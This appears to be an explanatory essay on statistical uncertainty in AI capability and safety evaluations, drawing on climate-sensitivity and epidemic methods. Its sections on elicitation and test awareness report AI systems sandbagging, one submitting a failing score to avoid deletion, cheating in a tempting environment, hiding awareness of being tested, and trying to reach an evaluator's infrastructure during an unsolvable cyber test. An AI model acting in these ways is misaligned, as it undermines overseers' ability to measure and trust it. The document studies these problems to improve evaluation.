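The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A value of L has a high probability only if it fits all three. In a simple example from Sherwood and colleagues, one source of evidence shows that S is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C, so S is between 3 and 4°C. Pooling the two would give some probability to 1°C, which the first source had ruled out.

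Pooling makes sense for competing models of the same data, while multiplying is better suited to sources that each add new information. Multiplying is riskier because if one source wrongly gives the true value almost no probability, the product will too, however strongly the other evidence supports that value. Sherwood and colleagues so tried to allow for unexpected errors in each source before combining them, which took a good deal of judgement.

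The result also depends on the prior. The main calculation used a prior in which all values of each feedback were equally likely, which is close to treating all values of L as equally likely. With 4 watts per doubling, a sensitivity S of 2 to 3°C corresponds to values of L from 1.33 to 2, while 6 to 7°C corresponds to only 0.57 to 0.67. The lower range of S therefore has seven times the prior probability of the higher one. If all values of S were treated as equally likely instead, the two ranges would have the same prior probability.

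The main calculation gave a 66% probability that S is between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Under other priors and assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reached a similar range in its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021. The panel used expert judgement, not a single formula, to combine the evidence. It also used emergent constraints, which are relationships found across many climate simulations between climate sensitivity and something scientists can observe or reconstruct. According to *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, the two assessments narrowed the range substantially for the first time in decades.

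| Assessment | Likely range (about 66%) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C, with no stated probability | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| Sherwood and colleagues, main calculation | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, limits across all tests | 2.3–4.5°C | 2.0–5.7°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

Most of the progress was at the low end, because all three kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C. The IPCC had high confidence in the lower limit of its 90% range but only medium confidence in the upper limit.

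### Errors that affect several kinds of evidence

The multiplication assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues examined how this assumption could fail and distinguished errors that cancel from errors that reinforce each other. A mistake about how strongly airborne particles cool the planet would probably push the historical and ice-age estimates in opposite directions. Ignoring that connection makes the final range too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

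They worried more about the pattern of warming. Climate simulations do not fully reproduce how fast some already warm regions have warmed. If carbon dioxide itself causes that pattern, the pattern will persist, and the estimates based on climate processes and on the historical record are both too high.

They tested the effect by splitting each error into a shared part and a separate part. The shared part has a standard deviation of 0.21, and the separate parts have standard deviations of 0.39 for the processes and 0.51 for the historical record. If all the errors were independent, combining the two estimates of L would give a standard deviation of about 0.34. Allowing for the shared part raises it to about 0.37, because combining the estimates reduces the separate errors but not the shared one. The 90% range for S from these two sources widens from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

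The effect is small because the correlation between the errors is only about 0.18. Two equally precise estimates with that correlation give as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, according to Clemen and Winkler's formula.

Such a calculation cannot include a shared error that nobody has thought of, so Sherwood and colleagues also tried leaving out each kind of evidence.

### One model, one vote

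Climate research centres around the world run the same experiments in computer simulations of the whole climate and pool the results. For years, analysts usually gave every simulation equal weight, a practice known as "one model, one vote" or "model democracy".

The climate simulations are not independent. Some centres submit several versions of one simulation, and others build on another centre's code. Norway's NorESM, for example, is based on the American CESM, so an error in the shared code would appear in both. Centres also know how much the world has warmed, and Sherwood and colleagues note that modellers may have chosen the strength of pollution's cooling effect to match that warming, or dropped versions with unusual sensitivities. Either choice would make the simulations agree more than the underlying science justifies.

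Reto Knutti, Benjamin Sanderson and other climate scientists developed a weighting scheme that considers both performance and independence:

weight = e^(−(D/A)²) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^(−(d/B)²) over all the other simulations)

D is the distance between a simulation's results and real observations, so a poor match lowers that simulation's weight. Each d is the distance between that simulation's results and another's. A near-copy has a d close to zero and adds almost 1 to the denominator, so two identical simulations together count as one. The constants A and B set how quickly the weights change with distance.

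Suppose two identical simulations each give a sensitivity of 5°C and two unrelated ones each give 3°C. With equal votes, the average is 4°C. Counting the identical pair as one vote lowers it to about 3.7°C. If the pair also matches observations less well, with D equal to A while the other two simulations have D equal to half of A, the average falls to about 3.4°C.

Supporters of equal weights have good arguments. Two simulations may give similar results because both are accurate, and a penalty for similarity would then reduce the weight of accurate simulations. A simulation that matches today's climate may also forecast a much warmer one badly. The analyst has to choose A, B and the observations to compare, and badly chosen weights can do worse than equal ones. One way to choose the constants is to treat each simulation in turn as the truth, but that test cannot reveal an error that all the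 simulations share.

The debate became more urgent before the Sixth Assessment, when the new simulations had climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Several were well above the range that other evidence supported, so weighting the simulations equally would have raised forecasts of warming. The IPCC did not treat the simulated sensitivities as direct evidence about the real one. It adjusted the forecasts using observed warming and its assessed range of sensitivity. Weighting simulations by performance and independence helps when they are the only evidence, but adding other evidence helps more.

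The British epidemiologists tested a simpler version of independence weighting by giving each type of data an equal share of the weight. The same approach would hardly change the combined estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If Barry's three logistic curves shared half the weight and the Weibull curve got the other half, the combined time horizon would fall from 7 hours 20 minutes to about 7 hours 9 minutes.

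### What AI evaluators lack and what they can borrow

Climate scientists can use energy balance to link an ice age to present-day clouds. Epidemiologists can relate R to the growth rate and the generation time because every infection comes from an earlier one. AI evaluators have no known law that connects a system's success on one-hour tasks to its success on 40-hour tasks, or either of these to the harm the system could help someone cause. Nguyen and Fithian had to discover the flat stretch in task difficulty from test results, and no theory predicts where others might be.

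Independent kinds of evidence are also scarce. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index use different methods, but both rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. If developers train their systems to do well on such tasks, both measures will overstate capability on other work. In Sherwood and colleagues' terms, these errors reinforce each other, so multiplying the two results as if they were independent would give too narrow a range. Evidence from experiments with real users, or from work judged by people, would probably add more than another index of benchmark scores.

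AI evaluators also have weaker data for checking their predictions afterwards. British epidemic modellers could compare a forecast with hospital admissions within weeks, and climate scientists can compare their projections with measured warming. Evaluators can check predictions of test scores, but a new AI system often replaces the old one before much evidence about its real-world performance arrives. But unlike climate scientists, who have only one Earth to observe, evaluators can run the same AI system thousands of times under conditions they choose.

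The same calculation for shared errors applies to estimates of AI capability. Suppose two estimates of a system's capability each have a standard error of 5 points, made up of an independent error of 4 and a shared error of 3 (4² + 3² = 5²). The standard error of their average is √(4²/2 + 3²), or about 4.1 points, compared with 3.5 if the errors were entirely independent. Averaging more such estimates will never bring the standard error below 3 points. The difficulty is estimating the shared error, which Sherwood and colleagues could do only after naming a specific cause.

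Evidence can be useful even if it gives only an upper or a lower limit. The IPCC gave limits at one end only for the historical record and the distant past. METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower limit, which evaluators could combine with an upper limit from another source. That source would need to be a test hard enough for the system to fail, and evaluators would need good reason to think it failed because it lacked the ability.

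## Capability that the tests do not show

An AI system may fail a task that it could complete with better tools, a larger computing budget, more training or more effort. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a system's full ability elicitation, and the ability that a test misses is the elicitation gap. In symbols,

C = S + G, with G ≥ 0

where C is the system's capability, S is the capability it shows under the conditions of the test, and G is the gap. An estimate of S can be too high or too low because of sampling. But G cannot be negative, so poor elicitation always makes a system look weaker than it is. A test result is therefore closer to a lower bound on C than to a central estimate of it.

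This holds only if the evaluator excludes memorised answers and cheating, which can push S above C. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The AI system tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service. If such an attempt succeeded and the evaluator scored it as a pass, the result would overstate the system's ability.

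*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR's original paper treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time on elicitation for two of the systems in its paper and less on the others. The gap between measured and actual capability may therefore differ between systems, which would distort comparisons.

### Tools and prompting

An AI system working on a long task needs agent software, which gives it tools and instructions and returns the result of each action. METR mostly uses two general-purpose programs, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the system acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one that other copies of the system rate highest.

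METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared ReAct and Triframe with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial programs that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own systems, and found little difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. One likely reason the commercial programs did no better is that people mostly use them interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering more help, as if a user were present.

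Other tests have found larger effects. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard program and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The odds of success were therefore 46% higher with Claude Code. If the odds rose by the same proportion on METR's tasks, the time horizon would be about 1.6 times as long, assuming a curve with β = 0.8 (1.46^(1/0.8) ≈ 1.6). METR's comparison may not have been precise enough to rule out a gain of that size.

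Starace tested five AI systems with three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best software than with the worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The Opus figure excludes runs that a software defect may have spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest agent software differed from the other two in its tools as well as its loop.

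Starace predicted, before collecting the data, that stronger systems would depend less on their software. The results did not support this, since Opus 4.7 gained more on the harder tasks than Anthropic's smaller systems did. Results from software repair do fit the prediction. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that richer software helped weaker systems more than stronger ones on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In a separate comparison, a richer program called OpenCode added about 6 points for Qwen3-Max and 2.67 for the newer Qwen3.7-Max. However, a stronger system solves more of a benchmark with simple software, which leaves less room for improvement, so a smaller gain there may not carry over to harder work.

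Older estimates of the gap are mostly out of date. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the software, whereas Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The older 20-point spread would probably overstate a current system's gap on the same benchmark. Some small systems still have large gaps, though. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of lightweight coding systems in which changing the software moved one system's score by up to 44 points.

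### The computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, an AI system may process on each task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best systems' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at 80% success, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens a system needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no system completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

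The extra tokens need not be expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million made about 8% more of the tasks solvable. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each additional point cost more than the one before.

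The gain varies greatly from one kind of work to another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six AI systems more tokens than published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
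| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual budgets were already high. This does not explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed.

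Some of these gains depend on help that real users might not have. In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the system whether each answer was correct and let it try again. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but someone asking an open scientific question usually has no answer key. The relevant gap therefore depends on what users can check.

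Newer AI systems tend to make better use of a large token budget, so testing with a small one can also understate how quickly capabilities are improving. For systems released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Further training

Using more computing power when a model runs can make up for some reduction in training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI research nonprofit MIRI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much at use to perform equally well. Performance eventually levels off as computing power at use increases, so the highest scores need both kinds of computing power.

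That estimate compares systems trained with different amounts of computing, so it does not show how much a finished system would improve with a little extra training on a particular kind of task. METR's researcher considered such a case when comparing agent software, and doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, would have more than twice the time horizon of GPT-5. This is an informed judgement about one pair of systems, but it gives an idea of the scale of improvement.

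Enough training can teach a system something it could not do before, so the evaluator has to decide how much training the estimate should allow for. Someone with a copy of the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it extensively, while a customer who uses it through a company's website usually cannot. The evaluator may therefore need to add a larger margin to the same test result if the system's weights are public.

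### Deliberate underperformance

An AI system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found in 2025 that AI systems could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a later case in which a system deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

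Anthropic has considered why a system might underperform outside an experiment. The system might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, as Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports. People could also instruct it to underperform.

A system that deliberately underperforms can score arbitrarily low, so this part of the gap has no natural maximum. It may be zero in almost every test and very large in a few, and an average allowance of, say, two points would be wrong in both cases. A report is more informative if it gives an estimate that assumes the system was trying, along with the evidence for that assumption. This evidence could come from detection methods that researchers have tried on AI systems with known hidden abilities.

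### A range that more data cannot narrow

McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each attempt ended. The table covers the runs with feedback. The last column is based on the assumption that attempts that ended because the system kept repeating an answer would have failed even with more tokens, while attempts that ran out of tokens could have either succeeded or failed.

| Benchmark | Solved | Kept repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Success rate with no token limit |
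|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 65.8–79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 64.7–69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 49.5–53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 68.7–69.0% |

Economists call this partial identification, which means that the data confine a quantity to a range and more data of the same kind do not narrow it. If McFadyen and colleagues ran a hundred times as many TerminalBench tasks with the same token limit, they would know the 65.8% and the 79.0% more precisely, but the 13-point gap would remain. They could narrow it by giving the unfinished attempts more tokens.

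A stronger assumption would also narrow the range. If unfinished attempts were no more likely to succeed than the attempts that had already ended, the success rate on TerminalBench would be at most 65.8 ÷ 86.8, or about 76%. But unfinished attempts are probably on harder tasks, so that figure may be too high. The upper limit would rise to 100% under the weaker assumption that better agent software could have rescued the attempts that got stuck repeating an answer.

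An evaluator could instead give the gap G a probability distribution and calculate a single Bayesian interval. But the test results provide information only about S, so even after a million more runs under the same conditions, the distribution for G would still be the one the evaluator assumed at the start.

### Extending the interval upward

Suppose the evaluator is willing to assume that the gap is no larger than some maximum, g. If the 95% interval for shown capability runs from L to U, the interval for capability runs from

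L to U + g

If the true capability C exceeds S by at most g, then C lies between L and U + g whenever S lies between L and U. The new interval therefore covers C at least 95% of the time. The lower limit stays at L because the system has already shown that much ability.

For a time horizon, the allowance is K, the largest factor the evaluator thinks possible, and the interval runs from L to K × U. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The table shows how the interval changes with K.

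| Largest assumed factor | Interval for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 (no gap) | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| 1.6 | 1 h 15 min to 9 h 20 min |
| 2 | 1 h 15 min to 11 h 40 min |
| 7 | 1 h 15 min to 40 h 50 min |

The factor of 1.6 comes from the SWE-bench Pro comparison, 2 from the METR researcher's judgement about further training, and 7 from AISI's larger token budgets. None of them is an estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The factor of 7 comes from cyber tasks with a low starting token budget, whereas METR checks whether its systems have enough tokens.

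An evaluator who treated the gap as ordinary error, with a factor of 2 in each direction, would get an interval from about 38 minutes to 11 hours 40 minutes. The lower limit would be needlessly low. A symmetric interval also implies that the original estimate is still the best guess, even though any gap would reduce the safety margin.

Allowances for different sources can overlap. If better tools could multiply the horizon by 1.6 and a larger budget could double it, the two together could multiply it by 3.2, but the total would be smaller if both made the same failed tasks succeed. Testing them together is better than multiplying separate allowances.

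### When the AI system suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers pre-release tests of AI systems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it chooses to behave.

The 96% is not the share of cases in which Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a system can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. But very few cases show how the system behaves when it does not consider this possibility, and those cases would best represent ordinary use.

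Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests represent ordinary use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of that behaviour is below about 0.6%. If only the 20 tests in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested represent ordinary use, that limit rises to about 14%. The model may have suspected a test even in some of those 20 without showing it. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness among its limitations.

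Awareness of being tested can make a system look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts AI systems to cheat. The system cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment.

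It can also make a system look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six AI systems respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

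The systems' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with only 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the systems. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The tests and real use were only approximately matched.

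We cannot infer the size or direction of the error in a measured propensity from how often a system is aware that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 on these grounds. Anthropic found that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but said little about how the choices changed.

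An interval for a propensity has to allow for error on both sides:

rate in real use = rate in tests + d

where d can be positive or negative. Suppose tests put a system's failure rate between 35% and 45%. If d could be anywhere from −37 points, the largest difference in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, to +27 points, the change for Fable 5.2, the rate in real use could be anywhere from 0% to 72%. Those figures come from different AI systems and different tests, so an evaluator would need to measure d for the system in question. OpenAI has started to track it by comparing test results with records of real use.

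## Estimating the distance to a danger threshold

Structural engineers can calculate the chance that a beam will break without knowing its load or strength exactly. They describe each with a probability distribution and calculate the probability that the load exceeds the strength. The same calculation gives the chance that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold, with the system's capability, C, in place of the load and the threshold, T, in place of the strength.

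Suppose the errors in C and T are independent and follow normal distributions, with means μC and μT and standard deviations σC and σT. The safety margin, T − C, is then also normal, with a mean of μT − μC and a standard deviation of √(σT² + σC²). The system has crossed the threshold if the margin is below zero, and the probability of that is

P(crossed) = Φ(−(μT − μC) ÷ √(σT² + σC²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

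A developer might estimate that the danger threshold is a time horizon of about 40 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, which makes it 95% sure that the dangerous level is between 15 and 107 hours. Its AI system has an estimated horizon of 12 hours with a standard deviation of 0.64, about what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies. The logarithms of 40 and 12 differ by 1.20, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.64²), or 0.81. The margin is therefore 1.48 standard deviations, and the chance that the system has already crossed the threshold is about 7%.

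If the tests understate the system's capability by a factor of two, for example because it had poor tools, its horizon is really about 24 hours. The chance then rises to about 26%. Other changes to the assumptions also matter:

| Assumption | Chance that the system has crossed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 7% |
| The threshold is exactly 40 hours | 3% |
| The threshold has a spread of 1.0 | 16% |
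| Capability has a spread of 0.87 | 12% |
| The errors in C and T have a correlation of 0.5 | 2% |
| The tests understate capability twofold | 26% |

The spread of 0.87 comes from the upper half of METR's lopsided interval, which extends to 5.5 times the estimate. The upper half matters here because the system could be over the threshold only if its capability was underestimated. The errors in the horizon and the threshold could be correlated if the developer derived the threshold from the same human timings as the horizon. Slow contractors would then make both numbers too high, and much of the error would cancel out.

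A developer can also start with an acceptable risk and work out how high the estimated horizon can be. In the original example, keeping the chance of having crossed the threshold below 1% would require an estimated horizon of no more than about 6 hours. If horizons double every four months, the developer would need to add protection about 11 months before its best estimate reached 40 hours. This is one way to quantify the margin that the European code of practice requires. However, the 1% figure depends on the far tails of both distributions, where there is the least evidence.

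### A threshold written in words

The 40-hour threshold and its spread are invented. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons contain no such numbers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a system reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. Anthropic already treats its leading systems as having reached CB-1.

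In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes some of the evidence. Participants had 16 hours to complete one of two tasks, the first on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the second on rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the first task and 14 of the 16 on the second said they could not have finished in time without the system. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the system often overestimated how original its ideas were.

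Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic has several measurements related to C but has not published a value for T. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled between the two systems, yet readers cannot tell whether CB-2 corresponds to 20 working days or 200. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of testing would give warning of a sudden leap in capability.

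Numerical benchmarks would help, but estimating the distance would still require judgement. Anthropic set some for Mythos 5.1, which exceeded several of them. In one test, it predicted the measured properties of unpublished RNA sequences better than 90% of 57 human specialists did. Anthropic regards such results as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It also relied heavily on expert reviewers, who found that the system had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often stated guesses too confidently.

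The reviewers sometimes disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 4 of how much the system helped, two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Most reviewers used an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released version. If so, the reviews slightly understate C.

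The wording of these decisions has changed. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of the company's *System card*. A policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out, according to *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

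A decision can depend on whether the standard is "we cannot rule it out" or "we judge that it does not cross." A developer that must act unless it can rule out a crossing, and that sets the limit for ruling one out at a 5% chance, would have to act in the original 40-hour example, where the chance is 7%. A developer that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would do nothing even at a 26% chance.

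Anthropic publishes no such probabilities, and in practice it has been more cautious than the second rule. It restricted access to some biology research capabilities in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged that neither model crossed CB-2. A developer's choice of safeguards may therefore be better evidence of its doubts than its formal decision.

Anthropic can also move the threshold. In August 2026, it narrowed CB-2 to the replacement of scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that this leaves out other routes to a new weapon. A narrower definition can increase the safety margin without any change in the AI system. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold or find a way around it if a system technically crosses it but seems harmless. That might be reasonable in a particular case, but comparing margins over time requires keeping the old definition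 alongside the new one.

### The rule of three

When the threshold is a maximum failure rate, a fairly safe AI system may pass every test, but that does not mean its true rate is zero. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

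Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. A Bayesian who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would arrive at about the same upper limit, but would expect only about 333 failures in the next million uses.

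To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Many systems that meet the standard would fail this test. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing. It would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance. The evaluator could allow a few failures and run more trials, so that fewer safe systems fail, but this would make the test more expensive.

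The trials must be independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials are 300 prompts with ten attempts each, and the system always behaves the same way on all ten, there are only 300 independent trials and the limit is 1%. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Few evaluators can run millions of trials, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if the AI system behaves well when tested. Two queries can both get a safe answer, but one might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion.

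Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, and proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each query in the test set.
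2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above each one.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that would turn up in a larger deployment, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing the harmful behaviour, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻³ probability. The size of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, so it is multiplied by 0.75. The straight line in step 3 means that it shrinks by the same factor each time the queries become ten times rarer. Its size is therefore 2.25 for the worst 1 in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst 1 in 100,000. The last figure corresponds to a probability of about 2%, or about once in 50 attempts.

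Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten.

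The direction of the errors is more reassuring. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the safety margin look too large.

The errors also depended on what the researchers were forecasting. The average error was a factor of about 6 to 7 for the share of queries that exceed a given probability. When they started from 1,000 queries, it was a factor of about 20 for the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

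These forecasts had no uncertainty intervals, and the largest deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, which the method does not account for.

Newer methods try to measure rare probabilities directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. They collect answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the AI system and weight each answer by

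probability under the real system ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the real system, the real system's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the real system with no harmful answers would only show that the rate is probably below 0.6%. But the real system might fail in ways that the unsafe version almost never does. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version would probably miss those failures, and the estimate would be too low.

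Another approach divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. If a system has a 1 in 10 chance of moving from each of six levels to the next, the whole event has a probability of one in a million. Small errors multiply, so estimating each step at 12% instead of 10% makes the final estimate about three times too high. The paper also reports that treating a system's internal activity as statistically independent leads mainly to overestimates of rare-event probabilities.

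Even scoring such estimates is difficult. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a billion and a method estimates 1 in 100,000. The estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the Brier score would add an average penalty of only about 10⁻¹⁰. The same paper therefore proposes a family of scoring rules for the probabilities of rare events.

All these methods are easiest to check when failures are common enough to sample directly, which is also when the methods are least needed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that also works on commercial systems available only through an online interface. The researchers found that its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever they ran both, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. A developer with a threshold of one failure in a billion would have to rely on the method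 where nobody has validated it.

### One success or four out of four

The right measure of success depends on the danger. An attacker who can check the results and try again needs an AI system to succeed only once, whereas a safeguard has to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four similar ones.

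| Measure | Result for the five best AI systems |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one success in a family | 100% |
| Consistent success across a family | 85.8% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

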